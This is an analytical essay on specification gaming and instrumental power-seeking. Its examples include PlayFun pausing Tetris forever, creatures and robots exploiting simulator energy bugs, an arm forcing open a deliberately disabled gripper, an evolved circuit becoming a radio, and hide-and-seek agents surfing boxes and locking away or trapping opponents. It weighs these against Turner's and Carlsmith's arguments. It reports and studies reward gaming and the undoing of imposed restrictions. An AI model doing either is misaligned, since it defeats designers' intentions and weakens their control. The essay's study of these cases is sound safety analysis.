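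The argument applies only to agents that can leave the first room. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm from DeepMind, never learned to do so, so changing its reward could not make it leave. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms could also bring back a sword. If it stays in the first room because a key is worth more than a sword, swapping the two values will make it leave to get the sword. Go-Explore can probably reach far more of the level, which should strengthen the tendency to leave the first room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be easier to retarget, and that training will therefore eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world.

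The counting is sound, but we know the reward here, as we do with the CoastRunners boat. Go-Explore used the game's own score. It left the first room and then, because of a bug, had a reason to stay in the last one. Both choices follow from where the points are. The designers also want players to leave the first room, so power-seeking in this sense includes a lot of good play. Turner and Tadepalli point out that their results don't prove that anyone will build misaligned AI that seeks power over the world, and they caution that a trained agent doesn't necessarily pursue the reward it was trained on.

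### How PlayFun decides what counts as winning

The agents described so far had learned or evolved habits that scored well, but PlayFun, which Tom Murphy built to play Nintendo Entertainment System games, looks ahead. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) explains how it works. The paper came out on 1 April in the proceedings of a joke conference, but the program is real.

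The console has only 2,048 bytes of general memory, which hold facts such as the player's score, position and number of lives. Murphy assumed that winning always means some number rises, so he recorded a short stretch of his own play and used a program to find bytes that tended to go up during it.

A single byte often isn't enough to track progress. In Super Mario Bros., level 2-1 comes after level 1-4, so the second number falls even though the player is advancing. The program therefore compares several bytes in order, like letters in alphabetized words, using the second byte only when the first is the same. This puts (2, 1) after (1, 4). PlayFun's objective combines many such orderings, produced from different parts of the recording, and gives more weight to those that rose most from the recording's beginning to its end.

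To choose its moves, PlayFun keeps 40 possible futures, each a sequence of button presses 50 to 800 frames long (up to about 13 seconds). It builds them mostly from short chunks of Murphy's own button presses. Because the game runs in an emulator, PlayFun can save the current position, try something and go back. It takes the first 10 frames of each future, tests how well they combine with all the futures, and plays the 10 frames with the best prospects. Then it replaces the worst futures and starts again. On a fast desktop computer, 16 seconds of play took about an hour.

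This makes PlayFun unusual among the classic examples. It can avoid a bad outcome because it has simulated that outcome, not just because similar behaviour scored well in the past. But it judges outcomes purely by numbers in the game's memory, and by that measure dying sometimes scored better than surviving.

### Dying as a shortcut

In Bubble Bobble, the player controls a dinosaur named Bub, who reappears in a corner of the screen soon after dying. PlayFun wasted Bub's first few lives. Murphy explains that when a character comes back quickly, death just looks like a fast way to get to the corner. Krakovna lists this as "Dying to Teleport".

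Something similar happened in Super Mario Bros. After Murphy had spent weeks trying to get PlayFun through level 1-2, it succeeded, then immediately jumped into the first pit of 1-3. Murphy thinks this may have been the best future it had found. Lives weren't part of the objective, going back one screen was only a small setback, and the alternatives probably made no progress.

PlayFun's ability to avoid death also depended on how far ahead it looked. When Mario dies, the game's memory hardly changes until he reappears at an earlier point, so PlayFun couldn't have detected the loss if its longest futures had ended before then.

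According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, an agent trained on the game Road Runner also got itself killed on purpose at the end of level 1 so that it couldn't lose in level 2. The entry doesn't explain how this helped, but dying may have let the agent use its remaining lives to replay part of the easier level, where it could earn points more safely.

In all these cases, the agent gave up a life to get something else, such as a better position or more time in an easy level. Whether this leaves the agent with more power depends on how many lives it has left and what it could still do with them. Bub's deaths seem to have left the agent with less power, since a spare life would help with most goals in the game and a quick trip to the corner would help with very few.

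### Pausing to avoid losing

In Tetris, PlayFun stacked pieces as fast as it could, because each one earns a few points when it lands, and didn't complete any lines. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed.

PlayFun could pause only because Murphy had pressed Start to get through the menus while recording his own play, which put that input among its chunks. Pausing also kept the objective from falling. Discussing similar behaviour in Bubble Bobble, Murphy suggests that a paused game probably registers as modest progress because some bytes keep going up, such as the one that tracks the position in the music. In Tetris, pausing therefore gave PlayFun a small, steady gain instead of a loss. An earlier version of PlayFun had sometimes filled all its futures with doing nothing, for much the same reason.

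In Bubble Bobble, the pauses were temporary. With Bub down to his last life, PlayFun played more carefully and paused when he was in danger. It once waited about a thousand frames (17 seconds), rejecting one possible future after another until it found a good one. It then resumed the game and killed three monsters in quick succession.

How much a pause preserves depends on what the agent can still do when it resumes. Suppose that a loss is final, and that we calculate POWER as in the ramp example, with a random value for each outcome where the agent can stay. An agent that has already lost has one outcome left, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that has paused just before losing has two, because it can stay paused or resume and lose, so its POWER is 2/3. If it could still reach ten outcomes, its POWER would be 10/11. Pausing Tetris therefore preserved only the option to resume and lose, which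 PlayFun never used.

Bub still had a way to win, and the pause gave PlayFun time to find it. POWER doesn't capture this benefit because it assumes that the agent plays perfectly and gains nothing from a longer search. For a program with a limited search, extra time to look for a good move is a resource, so the Bubble Bobble pause is a better candidate for power-seeking than the more striking one in Tetris.

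However, nothing in PlayFun's objective or its simulated futures represented the benefit of a longer search. It paused because its simulations showed that pausing avoided a loss while some numbers went up. The extra search time seems to have been a lucky side effect. Murphy suggests letting the program skip a turn, which would give it the same benefit without the pause button.

PlayFun may also have gained control over an opponent. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, when it was about to lose a hockey game, it exploited a bug that made a player on the other team disappear, forcing a draw. The list's source is a video that Murphy released in 2014. Removing an opponent would be useful for many goals in the game, and no designer meant it to be possible. If this description is accurate, it is the clearest gain in control of any case here, similar to crashing an opponent's program. But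 the one-sentence description doesn't show whether PlayFun's simulations predicted that the disappearance would prevent a loss or whether the search found the bug by chance while pressing buttons that looked good for other reasons.

PlayFun's pause in Tetris protected a set of numbers in the game's memory. This differs from self-preservation, as when an AI system resists being switched off, because nobody was about to switch PlayFun off. After a lost game, the program would still have been running and could have gone back to the menu and started another.

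The resemblance is closer in Bubble Bobble, where PlayFun was careless with Bub's spare lives but careful with the last one. An agent that values survival only as a means to an end should protect a life when losing it would set back its objective, and be willing to lose it otherwise. The same reasoning fits Mario's jump into the pit and the lives that Go-Explore gave up on its way to the treasure room. The argument that staying alive helps with most goals depends on death removing future options, which it often doesn't do in a game with spare lives.

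## Physics exploits: free energy, a disabled gripper and a circuit that became a radio

The agents in those video games mostly gained things that the designers had put there for players, such as keys and lives. Simulated creatures and robots have sometimes gained what researchers call "free energy", which appears because the simulator gets the physics slightly wrong. Energy is useful for almost any physical task, so these cases look like promising examples of gaining a resource, though what the creatures actually gained depends on how the errors arise.

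### How a simulator can create energy

Real motion is continuous, but a simulator calculates it in small time steps. The simplest scheme, the Euler method, works out each object's speed and the forces on it at one moment, then moves the object as if both stayed constant for the whole step. In reality they would change during the step, so the result is slightly off.

A weight bouncing on a spring without friction shows where this can lead. Let x be the weight's distance from its resting point, v its velocity, h the length of a time step, and ω (omega) a number that is larger the faster the weight bounces. The spring accelerates the weight by −ω²x, so the Euler method gives

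new x = x + hv

new v = v − hω²x

If the weight has a mass of 1, its energy is ½(v² + ω²x²). When we put the new values into this formula, the terms that mix x and v cancel, which leaves

new energy = (1 + h²ω²) × old energy

A real weight would keep the same energy, but the simulated one gains some at every step. If hω is 0.1, the gain is 1 percent per step, and the energy doubles after about 70 steps. With steps a tenth as long, the energy grows by only about 7 percent over the same time. Doubling ω, which makes the weight move faster, makes the energy grow about four times as fast.

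Collisions cause a different error. Many simulators check for contact only once per step, so an object falling at 1 metre per second, with steps of a hundredth of a second, can sink up to a centimetre into the floor before the simulator detects the contact. The simulator then pushes it out, often with a spring-like force that increases with depth. The object met no resistance over that first centimetre, but the floor pushes it back as if it had compressed a spring the whole way, so it leaves with extra energy of ½kd², where k is the floor's stiffness and d is the depth it reached before detection. If the steps are ten times as long, d can be ten times as large and the extra energy a hundred times as large.

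Shorter steps reduce both errors but take more computing time, which matters when a search has to simulate thousands of bodies. Ready-made simulators don't remove the problem. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey describe deficiencies and pitfalls in using off-the-shelf physics engines to evolve creatures.

### The creatures that fell, twitched and leapt

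Much of this work goes back to Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in 1994. Each had a body of connected blocks and a small neural network that applied turning forces at the joints, and the search evolved the body and the network together.

Sims measured the fitness of land creatures as their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, the search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some added a somersault to get further. A rigid tower that topples moves its centre sideways by about half its height, so a 20-metre tower would average 1 metre per second just by falling. The fault was in the fitness function rather than the simulated physics. Sims fixed it by letting each body settle to the ground before the measurement started.

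Falling is the only trick of Sims's creatures that involves a store of energy. A tall body holds potential energy from the start, and that energy could help with other goals. In another experiment, Sims made pairs of creatures compete for a cube. A tall creature could have reached it quickly by falling onto it, so Sims made taller creatures start further back. But a creature that falls over uses up all its stored energy at once to raise its score, and it can probably do less once it is on the ground.

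Peter Krčah later ran into the same problem when breeding creatures to jump. When he measured the height of a creature's centre of gravity, the result was sometimes a motionless tower. He then measured how high the block that started lowest rose off the ground, and some scores improved nearly tenfold. The creatures with those scores had a heavy head on a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and turned upside down as they fell, which lifted the foot high into the air without a jump.

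The free energy appeared when Sims evolved swimmers. The simulator used the Euler method at first, and creatures that quickly twitched small body parts built up errors that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The spring example may explain why small, fast movements worked. Sims later switched to a more accurate method that estimates its error and shortens the time step when necessary.

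When Sims selected for jumping, the creatures exploited an error in the collision code instead. If the corners of two body parts struck each other in a certain way, the error threw the creature into the air. Sims warned that evolving creatures will inevitably find any bug that leaks energy, even a rounding error.

Later cases support this. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes walkers from 2019 that pushed one leg into the other and slid along on the resulting phantom forces. In a 2015 entry, a creature meant to cling to the ceiling was scored on its average height and used a bug to snap out of bounds. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents also exploited their simulator by surfing on boxes.

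In the contest for the cube, some creatures pinned their opponents down or pushed them away, and others covered the cube so that the opponent couldn't get at it. This looks much more like a struggle for power, but Sims had given a higher score to the creature that ended up nearer the cube, and more still if its opponent was far away. He was therefore rewarding control over the cube and the opponent, so the creatures weren't gaming the score, and their control was mostly not a means to something else.

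### The soft robots that sank into the floor

In *Unshackling Evolution* (2013), Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues evolved robots made of small soft cubes, or cells. By default, a robot could have up to 1,000 cells in a 10 × 10 × 10 grid. Some cells swelled and shrank rhythmically by 20 percent, like muscle, while others were passive and either soft or stiff. In the basic version, fitness was how far a robot's centre of mass was from its starting point after ten cycles of swelling and shrinking.

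The published paper shows robots that crawl like inchworms or gallop, and it leaves out an earlier exploit. That story comes from Lehman and colleagues, whose co-authors include all four of the people who evolved the robots. It went like this:

1. To save computing time, the simulator estimated how finely it had to simulate each robot. It treated robots with fewer cells as more stable and gave them longer time steps.
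2. Over the generations, the robots shrank to only a few cells.
3. The steps were then so long that the lowest cells could sink into the floor before the simulator detected a collision.
4. The simulator corrected this by pushing the cells back up.
5. The repeated pushes made the robot vibrate and drift swiftly across the ground.

The simulator's builders knew that objects could sink into the floor. *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects* (Hiller and Lipson, 2012) describes a floor that is only as stiff as the cell touching it, because a stiffer floor would have forced the simulator to take shorter time steps. Hiller and Lipson accepted "significant floor penetration in some cases" because the overall behaviour still looked right. That was probably good enough for watching a single object come to rest, but a search that keeps whatever moves furthest is a much harsher test of the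 simulator.

The same description casts some doubt on the first step of the story. Hiller and Lipson give the longest safe time step as 1/(2πω), where ω is now the highest natural frequency of any link between neighbouring cells. Each link's frequency is √(k/m), where k is the link's stiffness and m is the mass of the lighter cell, so making the stiffest link four times as stiff halves the step. The formula doesn't include the number of cells. Cheney and colleagues may have used a different rule, or the later account may have simplified the real one. Robot size could still matter indirectly, because a very small robot can more easily do without stiff cells, which would allow longer steps.

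Their friction rule may also explain how vibration produced movement across the floor. A cell on the floor stays where it is until the sideways force on it exceeds a certain fraction of the force pressing it down. A vibrating cell presses only lightly on the floor for part of each bounce, so a weak sideways push can move it.

If the exploit arose in the basic version, where only distance counted, a small body was useful only because it led to longer time steps, so its value was clearly instrumental. In another version, Cheney and colleagues penalised size. A robot that used 400 of the 1,000 possible cells had its distance multiplied by 0.6, so a small body would have improved the score even without the exploit.

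Either way, a robot's body affected how accurately the simulator modelled it. This is hardly control over the test, because the robots couldn't choose the time step or use it for anything else. The researchers removed the advantage by raising the minimum size, adding damping where cells touched the ground and changing how the simulator calculated its time step.

### A force so large that it became zero

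Some physics exploits don't produce extra movement. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Feldt (1998) evolved programs to control a brake for aircraft landing on a runway. The plane hooks onto a cable attached to two drums of tape, and the program sets a new brake pressure every 10 metres. The program has to stop planes of 4,000 to 25,000 kilograms within 335 metres, without putting more than 360 kilonewtons of force on the cable or subjecting the pilot to more than 2.8 g. Programs received penalties for breaking these limits, so a perfect program would have a total penalty of zero.

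Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. According to Lehman and colleagues, who place the brake on an aircraft carrier, the programs applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulator then registered no stress on the plane, the cable or the pilot. A 16-bit counter rolls over in the same way when it passes its maximum of 65,535. Ordinary floating-point numbers don't usually do this, so the details may have been a little different.

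A plane with no force on it would never stop, so the simulator presumably calculated the braking separately from the stress. Feldt's published programs must have come from a corrected version, because the best of the 80 failed 392 of its 10,000 tests. Feldt also warned that the evaluation environment must be free of errors, since every evolved program depends on it.

This is a clear example of a score-only exploit. Even inside the simulation, the program gained no stronger brake or new way to stop a plane, and on a real runway it would have torn the aircraft apart. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar case, in which William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. When the physicists corrected their model, the next result broke a different law of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

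### Is free energy a resource?

Sims's twitching swimmers and the vibrating robots gained extra energy inside their simulations but couldn't store it. The energy appeared as movement, and water resistance or floor friction soon used it up. A swimmer that stopped twitching would have had no extra energy left to use, so the energy doesn't count as a resource.

The name "free energy" is also a little misleading, because these creatures didn't need a supply of energy to move. The muscles of Sims's creatures had a maximum strength but used no fuel, and the soft robots' muscle cells swelled and shrank on schedule no matter how much work they did. The exploits gave the creatures more force than their muscles could produce. The same bug would be much more useful in an artificial-life world where organisms need energy to survive.

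The better argument is that speed gives a creature more options, because it can get to more places before its time runs out. If it can steer, doubling its speed on flat ground quadruples the area it can reach. A measure like POWER would give the faster creature a higher score, since it assumes the best possible use of whatever the agent has. The creatures themselves made much less use of these options. Their networks were fixed for the whole trial, and a robot that drifts one way whenever it vibrates isn't choosing where to go.

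There is some evidence that free energy helps with more than one goal. Creatures gained it when researchers selected for swimming speed, jumping and distance along the ground. In each case the researchers rewarded only the movement, so the energy was a means to it. But all three goals involve moving, and free energy would not help a creature that had to balance an object or stay still.

In the 2005 video game NERO, robots evolve during play, and players place walls around them to teach them to find their way past obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game engine and let them walk straight up the walls.

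The wiggle is easier to count as a gain in options than the twitching is. A robot that can climb walls can reach almost any target, whatever its task there. How much it gains depends on the layout. If it could already walk around a wall, climbing only saves time. Suppose the way around takes 10 steps, the way over takes 4, and the discount rate is 0.9. A reward on the far side is then worth 35 percent of its full value to the walker and 66 percent to the climber. If the walls close off an area completely, the climber, like the seeker with the ramp, can reach places that the walker can't.

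The player also uses the walls to control where the robots go, so robots that ignore them reduce the player's control. This makes NERO one of the better physics examples, though still a modest one. The ability came from a bug, and once the developers fixed it, the robots went back to walking around the walls.

### The arm that opened its disabled gripper

Ecarlat and colleagues explored how many things a robot arm could do with a small box on a table. With a working gripper, the arm could grasp the box and even throw it into a basket. In a follow-up experiment described by Lehman and colleagues, the researchers disabled the gripper so it could not open or close. They expected the arm to do little more than push the box around clumsily.

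Instead, the search found a way to use the box to open the gripper. The arm pushed the box towards its base, drew the closed gripper in, and then swept the gripper quickly across the table. The impact with the box forced the fingers apart, and they closed firmly around it. The arm could then carry the box to many positions.

Of the physics cases, the disabled gripper looks most like an AI system undoing a restriction that people had placed on it. The arm regained the ability to grasp things, which the experimenters had deliberately removed and which would help with many other tasks. But the algorithm, MAP-Elites, differs from an ordinary search in a way that matters here.

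An ordinary evolutionary search looks for the one candidate with the highest fitness. MAP-Elites divides the possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the best candidate it has found for each square. It picks a stored candidate, changes it at random and runs it to find which square its behaviour belongs in. The new candidate takes that square if it is empty or holds a candidate with lower fitness. In this experiment, the aim was to collect controllers that together could move the box to as many places on the table as possible.

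Suppose, with invented numbers, that pushing can move the box to 20 squares and grasping raises the total to 80. The search then has 60 more squares to fill, and empowerment, which counts reachable outcomes on a logarithmic scale, rises from 4.3 to 6.3 bits. So the search's objective was very close to a measure of options. Forcing the gripper open was a means to this, because nobody rewarded grasping itself, but the wider range of reachable squares was the objective. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a system with some other goal would also try to widen its options.

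The options also belonged to the whole collection of controllers. Each one moved the box in its own way, and none had to keep a range of possibilities open. The same algorithm produced another well-known surprise with a six-legged robot. The map had a square for walking with no feet touching the ground, which the researchers expected to stay empty. The search filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

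A less famous robot arm is better evidence about instrumental gains. In 1996, Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to make a simulated arm reach a target in mid-air when the search suddenly began taking five times as long. A change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor, so it couldn't turn towards distant targets. The networks got around this by moving the elbow slowly away from the target and whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round by inertia. They repeated this until the arm reached the target.

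The objective here was only to reach the target, so recovering the ability to turn was a means to that end. But the researchers wanted the arm to reach the target and had never meant to disable the motor, so this was good problem-solving rather than specification gaming. Neither arm's recovered ability was both purely instrumental and clearly against the designers' wishes.

### Circuits that used more than their designers had planned

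An optimizer can exploit physical effects in real hardware that designers usually ignore, just as it can exploit errors in a simulation. Adrian Thompson evolved circuits to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, using a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. After 5,000 generations, a circuit did this perfectly.

Thompson found that some of the circuit's parts appeared to have no connection to the main circuit, yet it worked less well when they were switched off. It seems to have relied on subtle electromagnetic coupling between these parts and the rest. It also depended on quirks of that particular chip and worked only at the temperatures in Thompson's laboratory.

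The circuit used components that a human designer would have thought idle, but they were on the chip that Thompson had provided for the task, and the circuit gained no access to anything outside it. It also depended on one chip and one temperature range, so it could work in fewer places than a conventional circuit. Whether it counts as gaming depends on how far Thompson wanted a circuit that would work elsewhere. Lehman and colleagues mention it among the unexpected but valid solutions, while *Specification Gaming Examples* includes it as "Logic gate".

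In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to try to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular, repeating signal. According to the one-sentence entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, the search instead produced a radio that picked up signals from neighbouring computers. If the test measured only the circuit's output, a signal picked up from elsewhere would have scored as well as one the circuit generated itself.

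The circuit that became a radio is more plausibly a gain in resources than any of the free-energy cases. It gained access to a signal from outside its task, which it could use for as long as the signal lasted. Nobody had planned for this input. The experimenters wanted the circuit to oscillate, and reception was a means to that end. The title of Bird and Layzell's paper includes the phrase "novel sensors", and a new sensor can be useful for more than one task. For example, a circuit that had to keep time might also benefit from a steady outside signal.

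The gain was still narrow. Unlike the version of Carlsmith's grid system that breaks into other computers, the radio only picked up signals that nearby computers were already emitting. It couldn't change those signals or control the computers. It also depended on them, since switching them off would presumably have stopped its output, whereas a real oscillator would have kept running.

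## Hide-and-seek agents that surfed on boxes and locked them away

In an OpenAI experiment, agents playing hide-and-seek learned to stop their opponents from using boxes and ramps, although their reward depended almost entirely on who could see whom. This comes closer to a struggle for control that nobody rewarded directly than the earlier examples do. The evolved radio picked up signals from computers it couldn't influence, and Sims's creatures were rewarded for pinning down their opponents.

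In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) wanted to find out whether competition alone could produce complex skills such as tool use. When one side finds a strategy that works, the other side has a new problem to solve, and its solution creates another problem for the first side. An autocurriculum is the resulting series of tasks that competing agents set each other.

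### The rules of the game

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with randomly placed walls and rooms. The arena also has two ramps and three to nine boxes, all movable. At each step an agent can move in any horizontal direction, turn, grab the nearest object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

Each hider gets 1 point for every step in which all the hiders are out of sight, and loses 1 point if a seeker sees any of them. The seekers get the opposite. An episode lasts 240 steps, but for the first 96 the seekers can't move and nobody scores, so the hiders have time to prepare. Each hider can therefore earn at most 144 points. An agent that goes too far outside the play area, a square 18 metres across, loses 10 points.

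The agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp, so moving or locking one benefits them only if it helps them earn reward in some other way. They can learn such indirect strategies because training discounts later rewards only slightly, with a γ of 0.998. A reward 96 steps away still counts for about 83 percent of its value, so a hider can learn to do something at the start that earns reward only once the seekers begin to move.

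The agents trained by playing against each other. In the main experiments, hiders and seekers shared one policy network, which received each agent's role as part of its input. Runs with a separate network for each agent produced the same strategies but needed more episodes.

### Six stages of play

The strategies appeared in this order:

1. **Running and chasing.** The hiders ran away and the seekers went after them.
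2. **Fort building.** After about 25 million episodes, the hiders pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them in place to make shelters.
3. **Ramp use.** After another 75 million, the seekers dragged ramps to the shelters, climbed up and jumped in.
4. **Ramp defence.** About 10 million episodes later, the hiders began by dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there.
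5. **Box surfing.** After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers took a box to one of the locked ramps, climbed from the ramp onto the box, rode the box to the shelter and jumped in.
6. **Surf defence.** The hiders locked all the boxes in place before building their shelter. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* dates this to 458 million episodes.

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. Retellings sometimes make the learning sound much faster than it was. The subheading of Thor Benson's (2019) article for the news site Inverse says the agents needed only 4,000 games. That is roughly how many games ran in parallel, but the total was nearly 500 million.

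The later stages, such as taking control of the ramps, also appeared only where the arena made them worthwhile and the training batches were large enough. When the researchers removed the walls and put one agent on each side, only two stages appeared, and in some of these runs the hiders ran away, holding boxes as movable shields. Batch size is how much experience the algorithm learned from at once. Training with batches of 64,000 short stretches of play led to ramp defence, but training with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 never did.

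### How a seeker can ride a box

A person who stands on a crate and pulls at its front edge won't move it. Their hands pull the crate forwards, but their feet push it backwards just as hard. To move it, they would have to push against something else, such as the floor or a wall.

The simulated agents move by applying a force directly to their own bodies, whether or not they are touching the ground, and nothing receives an equal push in the other direction. Grabbing a box binds the agent to it, so an agent that grabs the box it is standing on and then moves takes the box along.

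Suppose the agent has mass m, the box has mass M, and the agent can push itself with force F. The box carries the agent's weight, so friction with the floor resists with a force of μ(m + M)g, where μ measures how rough the floor is and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The two move off together if

F > μ(m + M)g

If the agent could push only while its own body touched the floor, it could apply no force from on top of the box and would not move. Under OpenAI's rule, riding a box takes little more force than dragging it, because riding adds only the agent's own weight to the load.

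The seekers still needed a ramp, because the boxes were too high to climb without one. The hiders had locked the ramps at the edge of the arena, so the seekers couldn't use them to reach a shelter directly. But seekers could still climb a locked ramp, so they could bring a box to it and get onto the box from there.

Surfing gives a seeker height and mobility, as Quanta Magazine points out. Both would help with other goals. For example, if the designers changed the reward mid-episode to reaching an object behind a wall, a seeker on a box would be better placed than one on the floor. The seeker can also steer, unlike a soft robot that drifts across the floor because it vibrates. The reward was for seeing hiders, not for climbing or travelling, so the extra mobility was only a means. Surfing therefore gives a seeker more options, but only while it has a loose box and a ramp to climb.

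Surfing is less clearly specification gaming. The reward was sound, because a seeker that surfs to a shelter and looks inside has found the hiders, as seekers are supposed to do. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a briefing from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, still lists surfing as an example of specification gaming. This fits DeepMind's 2020 post, which counts exploiting simulator bugs as a class of specification gaming.

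The researchers seem to have had mixed feelings about surfing. They present it as the fifth of six impressive strategies, and Baker told Quanta Magazine that it was exciting to see. But in their paper they also list it among the "unwanted behaviors" that come from small inaccuracies in the environment, and they recommend research on how to prevent them. They were hoping for skills that make sense in a physical world, and riding a box by pushing against nothing isn't one of them. Surfing is probably a mild case of specification gaming, since it defeated the purpose of the simulator more than the purpose of the game.

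### Keeping tools from the other side

Hiders drag ramps away and lock them so that seekers can't use them, though hiders have no obvious use for ramps themselves. Depriving an opponent of a resource is a form of control because it limits what the opponent can do, even if the agent never uses the resource. Locking a ramp makes this control last until the episode ends, because the other team can't unlock it.

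Hiders also learned to keep the ramp from the seekers in a simpler arena, with one room in a corner, where agents could lock boxes but not ramps. They pulled the ramp into the room with them and then blocked the doors with boxes.

This kind of control takes time, and larger teams could gain more of it. While preparing for surfers, teams of two hiders locked 25 percent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. The gain per hider was modest, because if a single hider locked an average of 4 boxes, a team of two would lock 5 and a team of three about 5.4. Locking more boxes also didn't guarantee a better score. The hiders' average reward kept falling after they discovered the defence against surfing, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock everything.

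A result by Stavrianos, from a project Alex Turner mentored, helps explain who gains and who loses when one side locks the ramps. Stavrianos extends POWER to games with several players. A player's power is the best reward it could expect by choosing its actions perfectly while the others kept playing as they do now, averaged over its possible goals. In a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number, their powers add up to at least that number. They add up to exactly that number only if every player is already responding to the others as well as possible, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

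Apart from the penalty for leaving the area, a hider's reward and a seeker's reward add up to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side chooses one strategy for the whole episode:

- If the hiders leave the ramps free and the seekers ignore them, the hiders score 100.
- If the hiders leave the ramps free and the seekers use them, the hiders score −60.
- If the hiders lock the ramps, they score 80 whatever the seekers do, because locking takes some time away from building.

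The seekers' score is always the negative of the hiders' score. With these goals fixed, the agents have the following powers at each stage of the arms race.

| How the two sides play | Hiders' power | Seekers' power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramps free, seekers ignore them | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Ramps free, seekers use them | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Ramps locked, seekers would use them | 80 | −80 | 0 |

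In the first row, both sides have a lot of power because each could take advantage of the other's mistake. In the second, the hiders play badly and score −60, but their power is 80 because they could lock the ramps. When they do lock them, their power stays at 80 and the seekers' falls from 60 to −80. By this measure, the hiders gain no new ability by locking the ramps. They use one they already had, which leaves the seekers able to do much less.

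Stavrianos concludes that power becomes scarcer as players improve, because fewer mistakes are left to exploit. The theorem covers games in which everyone chooses once and at the same time, so it doesn't strictly apply to hide-and-seek, which lasts 240 steps. But it fits the order of events in that game. The hiders ignored the ramps until the seekers learned to use them, after about 100 million episodes. About 10 million episodes later, the hiders began to put the ramps out of reach.

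### Guards that imprisoned the thieves

In a less famous variant, the agents went further and took control of their opponents' bodies. The researchers scattered 50 food pellets around the middle of an arena and gave each seeker 3 points whenever either seeker collected a pellet. The hiders' reward was the negative of the seekers', so they had to protect the food, and being seen no longer mattered. The three hiders had seven long boxes and 100 steps to prepare before the two seekers could move.

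Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. Instead, after long training, the hiders learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed the seekers while the third followed at a distance, then quickly fetched a box without blocking the others' way out. They used two boxes to make the trap more secure.

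The trap was a means to an end, since the hiders were rewarded only for the food that the seekers failed to collect. In Sims's contest for the cube, by contrast, control over the opponent was part of the score. Control over the seekers would also help a hider with many other goals, such as winning ordinary hide-and-seek or collecting the food for itself if someone changed the rules.

But the trap is hard to call specification gaming, because the hiders' task was to protect the food and they did. The researchers had hoped to see bigger buildings, but they describe the trap as efficient and surprising, not as a failure. The trap was also possible only because the rules kept the seekers still while the hiders worked.

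In another variant from the same research, the hiders could eat food themselves while out of sight, and each piece reappeared elsewhere in a central square after they ate it. When the sides of this square were one-fifth as long as the arena's, the hiders built a fort around the whole square. When the sides were one-quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves, as if controlling the food were not worth the trouble.

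### Carlsmith's reading

Carlsmith cites the main experiment in support of instrumental convergence because the boxes and ramps can matter a lot to the reward, which gives both teams an incentive to control them. In this sense, the boxes and ramps are resources. He adds that competing agents also have an incentive to control what would be useful to their opponents, and suggests that something similar could happen between humans and AI systems.

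The experiment supports this to a limited extent. Hiders and seekers have exactly opposite goals, yet both learned to take control of the same ramps. The hiders who guarded food had a different goal, and they also learned to use boxes to restrict their opponents. None of the agents were directly rewarded for these behaviors.

The researchers also trained agents in this kind of arena with no opponents and a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. These agents moved the boxes a lot when only the boxes' positions counted towards unfamiliarity, but much less when everything the agents could observe counted. So they didn't make heavy use of the boxes under every objective. This is only weak evidence against Carlsmith's general claim, because the agents may have failed to discover strategies that would have served them well.

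Carlsmith's main caveat is that it's unclear how much planning to attribute to the agents. Unlike PlayFun, they didn't simulate possible futures before choosing a move. The policy network had a memory, which it needed to keep track of things out of view, but training adjusted its behaviour over hundreds of millions of episodes according to what had led to reward. A second network, which predicted future rewards, could see the entire arena during training. When the researchers limited it to what the agents could see, training with the same computing budget never got beyond ramp use. The agents didn't use this second network when they played, so much of the link between locking a ramp and getting a later reward was made by the training process and not by the agent.

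Baker and colleagues also tested whether the agents' skills carried over to other tasks, by training them further on each task and comparing them with agents that started from scratch. One task was to build a shelter around a cylinder, which sounds very close to what hiders do in the game. The hide-and-seek agents learned it slightly more slowly than the new agents and reached the same final score. They did somewhat better than the new agents on tasks such as finding a box, locking it and returning to the starting point. OpenAI says that an agent can build a shelter within the game but can't readily use that skill in other contexts.

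The policy was more flexible within the game. It had trained with two ramps and at most three hiders, but it still worked with three or four ramps and up to six hiders, and its performance declined only gradually. The agents had learned more than a fixed sequence of moves. But nothing suggests that they had a general idea that controlling objects is useful, which they could apply to a new goal. That idea is the part of Carlsmith's argument that matters most for advanced systems.

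His other caveat is that nobody was trying to stop the agents from gaining resources. The experiment seemed to him designed to see whether tool use would emerge, and the paper confirms that this was one of its aims. The researchers gave the agents boxes, ramps and the ability to lock them, and observed what they did. Such an experiment can show that agents will take control of objects when it is useful and permitted, but not whether they would continue if it were forbidden.

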